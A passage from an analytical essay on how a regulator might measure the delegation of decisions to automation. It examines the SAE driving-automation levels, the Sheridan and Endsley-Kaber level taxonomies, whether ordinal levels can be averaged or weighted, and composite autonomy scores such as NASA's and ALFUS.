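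In many systems, analysis and choice are hard to separate. Software that labels the applicant "high risk" has already applied a threshold that someone chose. If the bank refuses everyone with that label, the officer who types "refused" makes the choice in name only. The profile would show high automation of analysis and none of choice, but the applicant gets the same answer as at a bank whose software refuses people by itself. The bank also can't always check the analysis later, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

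This ambiguity matters most for degree of automation, where software that chooses gets a higher grade than software that analyses at the same level. A company that wanted a lower grade could relabel its recommendations as risk scores.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object to a separate hierarchy for each stage. A single scale is too simple for the mixtures of automation in complex workplaces, but adding scales, or letting the levels change with circumstances, risks producing descriptions of unique cases instead of general predictions. The objection is strongest against the design procedure, which needs such predictions. A regulator who only wants to record who does what can manage without them, but would still face thousands of possible profiles, most pairs of which can't be ranked against each other.

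*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises several other responses to the scales. Miller accepts that discrete levels can reveal some causal links between automation and human performance, but thinks they omit details needed to design the interaction. Naikar objects that levels record who does each task but not who can do it, so they miss changes over time. For example, bank officers may let software handle most cases on a busy day and take them back the next morning. A profile measured on the busy day would suggest that the bank had permanently delegated this work, although its officers could resume it at any time.

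Wickens defended the model in a retrospective. In Kaber's summary, he says that degree of automation emerges from applying stages and levels together, and that the models need both simplification and elaboration to account for discontinuities in how people respond to different levels. This defense gives a regulator little reason to add the levels into a total, because abrupt changes in people's responses are a reason to doubt that the levels are evenly spaced. Simplifying the model would not rank the two banks either. Merging the four stages into two, assessing the situation and acting on it, would still leave system X higher on assessment and system Y higher on action.

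Kaber still recommends using degree of automation for a first division of work when engineers are developing the concept of a system, and again in detailed design, to find other ways of dividing the work in case the automation fails. He does not include it among the methods he lists for systems already in operation, which are the systems a regulator would mostly measure.

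## The SAE levels of driving automation

The levels in SAE International's J3016 standard look more useful to a regulator because they describe products that people already buy and ride in. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives each driving feature (a single function of a car, such as automated parking) exactly one of six levels, from 0 to 5.

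The levels grade the *dynamic driving task*, which is the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. Most features work only in certain conditions. A feature's *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places its maker designed it for.

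### Four questions

Classifying a feature starts with whether it steers, controls the car's speed, or does both on a sustained basis. "Sustained" means that the feature responds to events, such as a slower car ahead, and keeps working between them. A feature that does neither is at level 0, and one that does only one is at level 1.

If it does both, the next question is who watches the road. If the driver has to, the feature is at level 2.

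If the system monitors the road, its level depends on who performs the *fallback*, which means taking over the driving or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves its design conditions. A system that relies on a person for this, even occasionally, is at level 3.

A system that always performs its own fallback is at level 4 if its operational design domain is limited and at level 5 if not.

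| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, when asked | Limited |
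| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" means that a level 5 car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm. It may also stay inside the United States if only the law prevents it from driving in Canada.

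### Three features classified

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead by accelerating and braking. It controls speed but not steering, so it is at level 1. Ordinary cruise control is at level 0 because it holds a fixed speed and does not respond to events. A feature that combines adaptive cruise control with steering to keep the car in its lane is at level 2.

A motorway traffic-jam system steers, controls speed and monitors the road in dense traffic. When it reaches a crash scene it cannot get past, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. It is level 3 because it relies on that person for the fallback. A system that looked identical on the road would be level 2 if its maker expected the driver to watch the road throughout, and level 4 if it could always bring the car to a safe stop without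 help.

A robotaxi that works in one city has nobody at the wheel. If a part fails, it performs its own fallback by turning on its hazard lights, parking at the roadside and calling for assistance. It is at level 4 and not level 5 because it can't drive outside the city. If it stops in front of a large object, a remote employee looking through its cameras might see that the object is an empty bag and tell it to drive on. SAE classes this as remote assistance, which leaves the robotaxi at level 4 because the system still does all the driving. But if the company sometimes needs a remote employee to perform the fallback, the robotaxi is at level 3, although its passengers might never notice the difference. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair counts the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving among the more important changes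 in the 2021 edition.

### Levels as declarations

Observation alone may not reveal a feature's level, as the rival traffic-jam systems show. According to SAE International, manufacturers assign levels to express how they intend a feature to work, and no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a level. For example, a Level 4 system must manage every fallback, but a system that failed in one fallback out of 100,000 would still have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure.

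Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's level. A level 5 feature remains at level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot drive. If the user of a level 3 feature falls asleep, their role is still to be ready to take over. A level 4 feature on a test vehicle also stays at level 4 even if a test driver supervises every kilometre.

A total based on the SAE levels therefore shows how much driving people are supposed to have delegated. Suppose robotaxis drive two million kilometres in a city in a year, half of that distance with test drivers on board. The total would count all two million kilometres as level 4, although people were supervising half of them. It would also count a driver who watched films in a level 2 car as watching the road. Correcting for this would require a separate record of what the people in the cars were doing, which depends partly on how well they understand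 their role.

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes a level together with its operational design domain as a promise the developer makes to the public. One advantage of declared levels is that a regulator can check this promise against events, for instance by counting how often people had to rescue cars that were supposed to need no rescuing. But such a check would not reveal a company that promised too little, which some companies may have legal or commercial reasons to do.

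### Whether the levels have an order

SAE International describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make the numbers labels that imply no order. In slides for a symposium on automated driving, Toshiyuki Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, similarly warns against treating a higher number as a sign of a superior system and suggests that "modes" might have been a better word than "levels".

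The reasons given in the standard support only a narrower claim, that the numbers imply no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The levels are clearly ordered by a different measure, the amount of driving that people hand over. From each row of the table to the next, the system's part never shrinks in any column and grows in at least one. All 15 pairs of the six levels pass this test, whereas 3 of the 45 pairs in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy fail it.

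The history of the levels also suggests that they are ordered. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a set of levels in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International largely adopted them in the first edition of J3016, issued in January 2014. It changed some names, defined supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task, and added level 5. SAE also says that it described distinctions providing a "step-wise progression through the levels", which is hard to reconcile with the numbers being only names.

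A regulator can treat the levels as an ordinal scale of who does what, but not of quality or safety. The size of the steps between levels is unknown, and the standard rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would blur the division of roles. Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, cited this rule to argue against labels such as "L2+", according to The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021).

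The ban on fractional levels also hides differences between features at the same level. One level 3 feature might need its user in every fallback and another in only one out of a hundred. A regulator who wanted to weight them differently would have to collect data on fallbacks. The digits 0 to 5 can't serve as the weights for D, the share of decisions delegated, but a regulator could choose a separate weight for each named level.

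### One car, several levels

Each feature has only one level, but a car can offer features at several levels. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. The driver can also switch off all the features and drive at level 0. To the user, these features work one at a time, so the level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

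This makes adding up easier in one respect, because each kilometre belongs to exactly one level and the distances at all levels add up to the total. But it also means counting cars will not work. Suppose someone uses such a car for the following commute.

| Part of the trip | Level | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, driven by hand | 0 | 6 km | 12 minutes |
| Free-flowing motorway | 2 | 30 km | 18 minutes |
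| Traffic jam on the motorway | 3 | 10 km | 30 minutes |
| Automated parking | 4 | 0.2 km | 2 minutes |

At level 3 and above, the system does the whole dynamic driving task. In this example, those levels account for 22% of the distance but 52% of the time. The shares differ because the traffic-jam feature works only at low speed. A regulator who classed each car by its most advanced feature would record a level 4 car and might conclude that its owner had delegated all the driving. Sales figures cannot show which features people use, so any of the better measures would require records from the cars.

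### Two axes in one number

The standard also combines the division of work between person and system with the conditions in which that division applies, although the two can vary independently. SAE International acknowledges that it collapsed them into one set of levels for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have been at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to include its level and its operational design domain.

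The combination matters most at the top of the scale, where levels 4 and 5 divide the work in the same way and differ only in where the system can drive. On any given kilometre, a passenger in a level 5 car hands over no more of the driving than a passenger in a level 4 robotaxi.

A regulator who totals kilometres of delegated driving should therefore give levels 4 and 5 the same weight. Suppose a level 4 robotaxi limited to one city drives 100 km a day, while a level 5 car, which can go anywhere, drives 150 km. If both have a weight of 1, the level 5 car contributes 1.5 times as much to the total, in line with its distance. If level 4 had a weight of only 0.8, the contributions would be 80 and 150, and the level 5 car would appear to account for almost twice as much delegated driving. This is because the wider conditions it can drive in would count twice, in the extra distance and again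 in the weight.

Counting features sold would create the opposite problem. A level 4 feature might park a car in one garage or drive it across most of a country. Without distances, the regulator could not tell these apart and would have to grade the operating conditions separately.

### What the levels leave out

Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding, are both at SAE level 0 because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, a system that brakes without asking the driver would be at about level 7. The levels differ so much because the older list applies to a single action, while SAE's levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving over time.

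Leaving out two seconds of braking a year barely changes a total measured in kilometres. But those two seconds may decide whether a pedestrian lives, so the omission could be large in a total that weighted decisions by their consequences. The omission also makes the count inconsistent, because emergency braking is part of the system's driving at levels 3 to 5. The same manoeuvre therefore counts as delegated in a robotaxi but not in an ordinary car.

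Trip planning falls outside the levels too. SAE International treats it as the user's decision, even when navigation software picks the route. It also notes that a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may automate its timing, routes and even destinations. Suppose two delivery companies use level 4 vans, but a dispatcher decides where each van goes at one company and software decides at the other. The second company has delegated many more of its business decisions, but a total based on SAE levels would not reflect this difference.

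The four questions also leave out how quickly a person can take back control. Features at levels 1 to 3 give up control immediately when the user asks. At levels 4 and 5 the system may delay, for example until it has left a convoy in which the gaps between vehicles are too small for a human driver. Some vehicles at these levels have no driver controls, though passengers may be able to demand a stop. A regulator concerned mainly with people's ability to overrule machines would want to record this separately.

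### When nobody answers the request

Level 3 allows a person to stop watching the road but still requires them to drive when asked. Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-level list, and Inagaki examined what happens if the person does not respond. The time available is short, and Inagaki notes in his slides that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 333 metres during a ten-second takeover.

They worked from the 2016 edition of J3016, in which the system disengages "an appropriate time" after asking the user to take over. If the user has not responded by then, nobody controls the car. Inagaki and Sheridan compared this baseline with three other designs, which they took from the ten-level list and a later addition to it, level 6.5:

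- In the level 5 design, the system disengages only once the person is driving. If that never happens, it continues towards a safe stop.
- In the level 6 design, the person can refuse to take over, and the system then continues towards a safe stop. If the person neither takes over nor refuses, it disengages as in the baseline.
- In the level 6.5 design, the system tells the person to take over at once and disengages almost immediately.

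They compared the designs by their expected value. Let p be the probability that the person takes over, a the benefit if they do, b the benefit if the system handles the situation itself, and c the cost of a car that nobody controls. Then

baseline = p·a − (1 − p)·c

level 5 design = p·a + (1 − p)·b

With invented values of p = 0.9, a = 100, b = 80 and c = 1,000, the baseline scores −10 and the level 5 design scores 98. The level 6 design scores 44 if half of the people who do not take over have explicitly refused to. The level 6.5 design comes last, because fewer people manage to take over in time and those who do may drive badly.

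For any positive b and c, the level 5 design beats the level 6 design, which beats the baseline, if people take over equally often in all three. That condition is doubtful, because people who know the car will stop by itself may not bother to respond. But with the values above, the level 5 design would score 80 even if nobody responded, so a lower response rate would put it behind only if an uncontrolled car did little harm.

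Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that level 3, as the 2016 edition defined it, was not a sensible goal for engineers. They also thought that the best design fit neither that edition's level 3, where the person performs the fallback, nor its level 4, where the system does not depend on the person to respond. It matched level 4 in the 2014 edition, where the system kept control if the driver ignored a request. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) states that the revision preserved the functional distinctions of 2014, but the comparison suggests that at least this distinction had changed. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed either widening level 3 or inserting the old level 4 between the 2016 levels 3 and 4.

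SAE International left less of a gap in the 2021 edition, where a level 4 feature may alert the person to resume driving as long as it can always stop safely if they ignore the alert. The level 5 design therefore belongs at level 4 if the system can guarantee a safe stop, and at level 3 if it can stop safely only in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder.

The original question remains open for other level 3 cars. A car may have what the standard calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its lane if the user never responds, but the definition of level 3 does not require one. One level 3 car might therefore stop with its hazard lights on while another keeps driving with nobody in control. The regulator would have to base the weight for level 3 on an average of such cases or separate them.

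### The revision of J3016

SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the 2021 edition together. ISO published its version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as ISO/SAE PAS 22736 (PAS stands for "publicly available specification"). This is still the published edition in 2026, but a revision is under way. iTeh's catalogue entry lists the document as "to be revised", with a start date of June 2023 and a completion date of October 2025 for that stage. The entry from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the new project to August 2023. The project's planned number, ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, marks it as a committee draft for a technical specification.

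The revision could leave the levels largely unchanged. In the 2021 interview, the committee's chair compared J3016 to a constitution and wanted to keep it general, while other SAE groups wrote more detailed definitions consistent with it. Other standards already depend on J3016. For example, ISO's working draft *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which covers judging the safety of such systems after release, uses the 2021 definition of an automated driving system.

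However, even a small change in the definitions could distort a regulator's figures. The definition of level 4 changed between 2014 and 2016, so a rise in level 4 driving across those years could have come partly from the new wording. A regulator could guard against this by storing the answers to the four questions for each feature, along with what the car does when nobody responds, and reassigning the levels whenever the definitions change.

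## Whether levels can be added and averaged

Firm A makes half of its decisions at level 2 of the ten-level list, where software offers the options and a person picks one, and half at level 9, where software acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. Firm B makes all its decisions at level 6, where software acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If the decisions are all the same size, the average level is 5.5 at firm A and 6 at firm B, which suggests B has delegated slightly more.

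Replacing the numbers 2, 6 and 9 with 0.05, 0.30 and 0.95 keeps the levels in the same order. But firm A now averages 0.50 and firm B 0.30, so A seems to have delegated much more, even though neither firm has changed anything.

The average fails a general test from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. The numbers on each type of scale can be changed in certain ways without losing information, and a statistic suits the scale only if its result holds after every such change. On an interval scale, we can multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Averages suit this scale because a week that is warmer on average than another in Celsius is also warmer in Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, we can renumber the levels in any way that keeps their order, and one such renumbering reverses the order of firm A's and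 firm B's averages.

Averaging the level numbers assumes that the steps between levels are equal. Narens (1981) notes that choosing a type of scale involves empirical assumptions about the thing measured, and this one could easily be false. Firm A ranks above firm B whenever the step from level 6 to level 9 is larger than the step from level 2 to level 6. People lose the choice itself but keep a veto in the step from 2 to 6, then lose the veto and the guarantee of being told in the step from 6 to 9. A regulator who thinks a veto preserves most of a person's control will rank A higher, and one who thinks people rarely use it will rank B higher. The level numbers put level 6 at 57% of the way from 2 to 9, which ranks B higher, but any position below 50% would rank A higher.

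Renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change which level is the median, but the median is still of limited use. Firm B's median is level 6. For firm A, any level from 2 to 9 is a median. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, but that is an average, which Stevens ruled out for ordinal scales. The median can also stay the same when delegation changes a lot. If a firm with all its decisions at level 2 moved 49% of them to level 9, its median would still be 2.

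Stevens was less strict in practice than his test suggests. He admitted that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them had often led to fruitful results, and saw no good purpose in banning it. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. An average may therefore be good enough to distinguish a firm that works mostly at levels 1 to 3 from one that works mostly at levels 7 to 9, but not to distinguish A from B.

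### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists have argued over this problem in surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers often number the answers and compare two groups' averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that with large samples some order-preserving change to the scale will almost always reverse such a comparison. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which has a long upper tail. A companion paper of empirical results, with the same title, covers nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and disability, none of which follows from the order of the answers alone.

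Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) argue in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that a reversal can be mathematically possible and still require people to use the answers in an implausibly uneven way. This is a reasonable defence of a survey that asks for a number from 0 to 10, because people who see evenly spaced numbers may well space their answers to match. It is much weaker for levels of automation, because Sheridan and Verplank did not set out to space their levels evenly. The step from 7 to 8 changes only the reporting, but it counts for as much in the numbering as the step from 5 to 6, which lets software act without approval.

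Like a survey answer, each level also covers a range. Even with a perfect weight for level 6, systems with very different veto periods would count the same.

### A comparison that needs no weights

Firm C makes half of its decisions at level 6 and half at level 9. Firm A differs only in having level 2 in place of level 6, and firm B only in having level 6 in place of level 9, so any weights that rise with the level put C above both. Comparing the shares of decisions at or above each level shows this more generally.

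| Share of decisions at or above | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 7, 8 or 9 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Level 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

C's share is never lower than A's and is higher in one row, and the same is true of C and B. Statisticians call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. It settles the ranking because an average weight can be written as a sum of steps. If S(k) is the share of decisions at or above level k, then

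average weight = w(1) + Σ [w(k) − w(k − 1)] · S(k)

where the sum runs from level 2 to level 10. Every step in the weights is positive, so a firm with larger shares must have a larger total. C leads A by half of w(6) − w(2), and leads B by half of w(9) − w(6). A and B have no such relation, because B has the larger share in one row and A in another. One can then put either firm ahead by making the steps large where that firm leads, which is how Bond and Lang obtain their reversals.

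With these shares alone, a regulator could compare a firm with itself a year earlier and report a rise in delegation whenever no share had fallen and at least one had risen. Both changes considered for the loan office, adding recommendations to the hand-decided files and taking officers off the assisted cases, would count as rises without anyone choosing a middle weight. The regulator could also limit the shares, for example to a maximum of 20% of decisions at level 7 or above.

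But many pairs would stay unranked. If every mix of ten levels is equally likely, the chance that one of two randomly chosen firms dominates the other is one in five. For n levels the chance is 2/n, so merging the ten levels into three (by hand, with advice, by software alone) would raise it to two in three, but would also hide every change within a group. Real firms' mixes are not random, and if a firm is steadily automating, its current mix may well dominate its earlier ones.

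Dominance also doesn't measure amounts of delegation. If level 1 has a weight of 0 and level 10 has a weight of 1, the order of the levels alone allows D for firm B to be anything between 0 and 1. A regulator who wants a total needs information beyond that order to set the weights.

### Where weights could come from

The regulator could stipulate them. Bank regulators did this for credit risk in 1988, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, gave each broad class of asset a risk weight. Loans to companies had a weight of 1, home mortgages 0.5, and the government debt of most rich countries 0. Banks had to hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least 8% of the weighted total. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

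The weights gave regulators a total to compare across banks, and banks soon learned to reduce it. A loan to a weak company had the same weight as a loan to a strong one, so a bank could sell its safest company loans and keep the riskier ones, which paid more interest. Unused credit lines of up to a year needed no capital, so banks offered lines that lasted 364 days. From 2004 the committee let large banks estimate risk with their own models, but supervisors later found that different banks' models gave quite different weights to the same assets. In 2017 the committee limited how much capital a bank could save by using its own models.

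Stipulated weights for levels would invite similar moves. If level 5 had a weight of 0.5 and level 7 a weight of 0.9, a bank with 300 decisions at level 7 could cut their contribution to the total from 270 to 150 by adding a button that an officer clicks without reading. It could also shorten the veto period for decisions at level 6 without changing their weight. Bank regulators can at least correct risk weights by comparing them with later losses, but delegation has no equivalent of a defaulted loan to show that a weight was too low.

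Another option is to ask experts. Stevens's own field has a precedent, the sone scale of loudness, for which listeners judged how many times louder one tone was than another. A British committee had spent seven years debating whether such measurement was possible. One member argued that a numerical law of sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. Stevens replied that consistent judgements of ratios were enough to establish a ratio scale.

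Experts could judge levels in the same way, by saying how many decisions at level 4 delegate as much as one at level 9. If they say four, w(4) is a quarter of w(9). The regulator can also check whether their answers are consistent. Experts who put level 4 at half of level 6, and level 6 at half of level 9, should put level 4 at a quarter of level 9 when asked directly. But while listeners all hear the same tone, each expert reads a one-line description and imagines a system that fits it. Two experts may give level 6 different weights because they imagined different veto periods, and averaging their answers would hide that.

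A more ambitious approach tries to derive the sizes of the steps from rankings. For length, the sizes come from a physical operation, such as laying two rods end to end. Narens and Luce (1986) explain that numbers can represent such a quantity if the number for two objects combined is the sum of their separate numbers, which leaves only the unit to choose. Levels of automation don't meet this condition, because two decisions at level 3 do not combine into one at level 6.

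In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a scale can be constructed without such an operation if two factors jointly determine an order. Their method is called *conjoint measurement*. To use it, a regulator would ask people to rank combinations of a level and a loan size by how much each delegates. Suppose people judge that level 6 on a $20,000 loan delegates as much as level 9 on a $10,000 loan. If the amount delegated is the loan size times the level's weight, w, then w(6) is half of w(9).

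This works only if the rankings fit together, which the regulator can test. For example, suppose people make two judgements:

- Level 9 on a $10,000 loan delegates at least as much as level 6 on a $20,000 loan.
- Level 6 on a $5,000 loan delegates at least as much as level 4 on a $10,000 loan.

The first judgement implies that the weight w(9) is at least twice w(6), and the second implies that w(6) is at least twice w(4), so w(9) must be at least four times w(4). A set of weights can therefore represent people's judgements only if they also agree that level 9 on a $5,000 loan delegates at least as much as level 4 on a $20,000 loan.

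Conjoint measurement is more informative than stipulation because it can fail, and failure is quite likely. People might rank level 9 below level 8 for large loans, because the software would probably report those, and above it for small ones. The levels would then have no fixed order, let alone fixed weights. Even rankings that pass every test do not fully determine the weights, since squaring all the sizes and all the weights would not change the rankings. The regulator would have to add the assumption that a $20,000 loan counts exactly twice as much as a $10,000 one. The result would also describe what people think delegation is, which may differ from how software affects their influence.

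Weights could instead come from measured effects on people, such as how often they catch the software's errors at each level. Such weights would at least rest on observed behaviour, but different effects may well imply different weights.

### NASA's function-by-function scores

Engineers have built composite scores without first settling whether levels can be added and averaged. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), describe one that NASA tried out on plans for a crewed vehicle, the Orbital Space Plane, to find out how autonomous each function of its flight management software should be. They classed each function as observing, orienting (analysing), deciding or acting, much like the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and wrote a separate list of eight levels for each class.

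For each function, an engineer answered 35 questions, mostly on a five-point scale. Some concerned trust, such as how well a person could tell when to override the software. Others concerned costs and benefits, such as how much code the function needed and how little time there was to act. A spreadsheet weighted the answers to calculate the highest level that people would trust and the level that the costs and benefits justified. The team took the lower of the two. For the decision whether to abort on the launch pad, the levels were 5.84 for trust and 6.50 for costs and benefits, so the team recommended 5.84.

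Taking the lower of two levels is safe on an ordinal scale, because renumbering cannot change which is lower. The weighted sums behind the two limits do not have this protection. The decimals in 5.84 mean very little, because Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the formulas to make an output of 5 correspond to level 5. They acknowledged this and said that the scores could mainly show which functions leaned towards more autonomy.

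They also warned that a 5 for acting does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting. This could make averages of their scores for 137 functions misleading. They concluded that deciding tended to be the least autonomous class in each phase of flight. During ascent, however, the six deciding functions average about 5.7, while all three observing functions score 4.00. Which class is less automated depends on how a 4 for observing compares with a 5.7 for deciding, which cannot be determined from the scores.

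The team did not combine the functions' levels into a score for the whole vehicle. It thought a system should be described by the level of each of its functions. The Orbital Space Plane never flew, but NASA later created a similar tool, FLOAAT, and used it for the Crew Exploration Vehicle. Jeremy Hart's 2007 thesis, *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, tested the tool's accuracy by building prototypes of functions that bring two spacecraft together.

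### ALFUS and its successors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a broader project in 2003, with working groups from the armed forces, other agencies and industry. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the result. ALFUS scores an unmanned vehicle on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. The group included the last two so that a washing machine would not count as highly autonomous just because it needs nobody during a wash cycle.

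Each axis has its own measurements. Those for human independence include the share of mission time during which people intervene, the share of the plan that people write in advance, and the operator's workload. The group also considered using Sheridan's levels to measure this axis but left the matter for further study.

To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into subtasks, scores each subtask on each measurement, and averages the weighted scores from the subtasks up to the whole mission. In one example, moving to a safe distance scores 6 on a measurement with a weight of 1 and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2, so its score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

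A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Under the published arithmetic, a subtask that scored 10 on both measurements would get 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and they allowed only weights of 0 and 1 for measurements until they had guidelines.

Working group participants said that the steps between levels might not be equal, and some wanted a logarithmic scale. They also asked whether a vehicle that scores 5, 5 and 5 on the three axes is comparable to one that scores 2, 5 and 8 or one that scores 7, 2 and 6, since each set adds up to 15. The equal sums seem to mean little, because squaring every score keeps the levels in the same order but changes the totals to 75, 93 and 89. The group generally thought that a single index would be too simple to convey much about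 autonomy.

In slides on the project, also titled *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang compares three ways to combine measurements on the mission axis. Adding them is easy, but a good total can hide very poor performance on one measurement. Taking the lowest avoids this, but it can force developers to pay for improvements that the mission does not need. If all the measurements share one scale, renumbering its levels in the same order does not change which measurement is lowest. A hybrid would add scores within each of four categories and take the lowest of the four totals, so it would still depend on the spacing of the scales.

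ALFUS moved to an SAE committee in January 2008. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) said that nobody had yet established a simple quantitative measure of autonomy and that existing models required extensive testing. It proposed testing a robot's components without reference to any mission. ALFUS's three axes are still used in drone testing. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) scores small drones on each axis and combines the results into a fourth score, and the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) acknowledges the similarity to ALFUS.

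The component-based method, known as NCAP, adds a drone's autonomy level, from 0 to 3, to a score for its components. In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) applied it to seven drones, using ten features such as flight time, weight and number of sensors, and calculated the component score in five ways. With equal weights for the features, drone B came last by three of the methods, sixth by one and second by another, all from the same data.

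The choice of method also affects the sum. Drone F, which a person flies entirely by remote control, has no automation beyond its sensors and is at level 0. Drone B builds a model of its surroundings and is at level 1. Dividing each feature by the highest value among the drones gives B a total of 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 and F a total of 0 + 0.39 = 0.39. Multiplying the features together instead gives B 3.29 and F 3.81, so F appears more autonomous. Hertel and colleagues reject the addition because a class and a performance score are too different to add, and they plot the two on separate axes. But they then calculate each drone's distance from the best one, which again treats a step in level as equivalent to a fixed amount of performance.

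### Level and stakes

Most of these composites also measure something other than delegation. A longer flight time does not mean that a drone makes more of the decisions, and a harder mission may matter more without leaving people less to do. Regulators likewise have to decide whether to combine stakes with delegation in one score. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that whether a system is autonomous does not determine whether it is problematic. Software that plans a robot's path is generally uncontroversial, while software that uses facial recognition to pick out human targets is deeply controversial, though both may act with the same independence.

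In the formula for D, the stakes belong in v, not w. ALFUS similarly allows one set of weights for measurements and another for tasks, some of which are critical to a mission while others only share information.

Suppose a bank's software makes 900 address changes at level 9 and advises officers on 100 mortgage applications at level 4, with level weights of 0.95 and 0.2. If every decision counts equally, D is 87.5%. If a mortgage application counts 50 times as much as an address change, D is about 31%. If the regulator also raised the level weight for mortgages to 0.4 because mistakes there do more harm, D would rise to about 48%, although the software does no more than before and v already accounts for that harm.

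Keeping the two separate also lets a regulator do more without level weights. It could sort decisions into a few classes by stakes and check for dominance within each class. If the shares at or above each level have risen in every class, and the number of decisions in each class has stayed the same, then D has risen for any sizes and increasing level weights the regulator might choose. The second condition is needed because D also depends on the mix of decisions. If the bank received twice as many mortgage applications and handled them exactly as before, D would fall from 31% to 26% even though officers had taken back no decisions.

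## Experiments on what changes as the level rises

If people's involvement in a task fell steadily as its level of automation rose, a regulator could measure the loss and use it as the weight. Suppose loan officers can answer 80% of questions about their current cases when they decide by hand, 60% when software recommends a loan, and 40% when software decides and they only watch. The recommendation lowers their score by 20 points, half the 40-point drop under full automation, so its weight would be (80 − 60) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

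The calculation works only if the loss grows with the level, differences in the measure can be compared, and different measures give the same weight. If the officers' score for taking over after a breakdown went from 80 to 75 to 40, the same recommendation would have a weight of only 5/40, or about 0.13.

### Early experiments

People who have been watching a machine do a task often struggle to take over when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied it using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept over the task was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Possible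 causes include complacency, loss of skill, changes in feedback, and a shift from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

One experiment suggested that intermediate levels keep people better prepared than full automation does, but Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment had more mixed results. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of a ten-level taxonomy, and the automation failed several times. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered worse from failures if they had no part in carrying out the actions. When the computer selected the action, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, though performance was only slightly better. Performance was significantly worse when people and the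 computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

These results would give the levels very different weights. In Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, the computer carries out actions alone from as low as level 3, so a weight based on recovery from failures might be high near the bottom of the scale. The computer selects actions alone only from level 8 upwards, so a weight based on lost situation awareness could drop near the top, where most people would say delegation is greatest.

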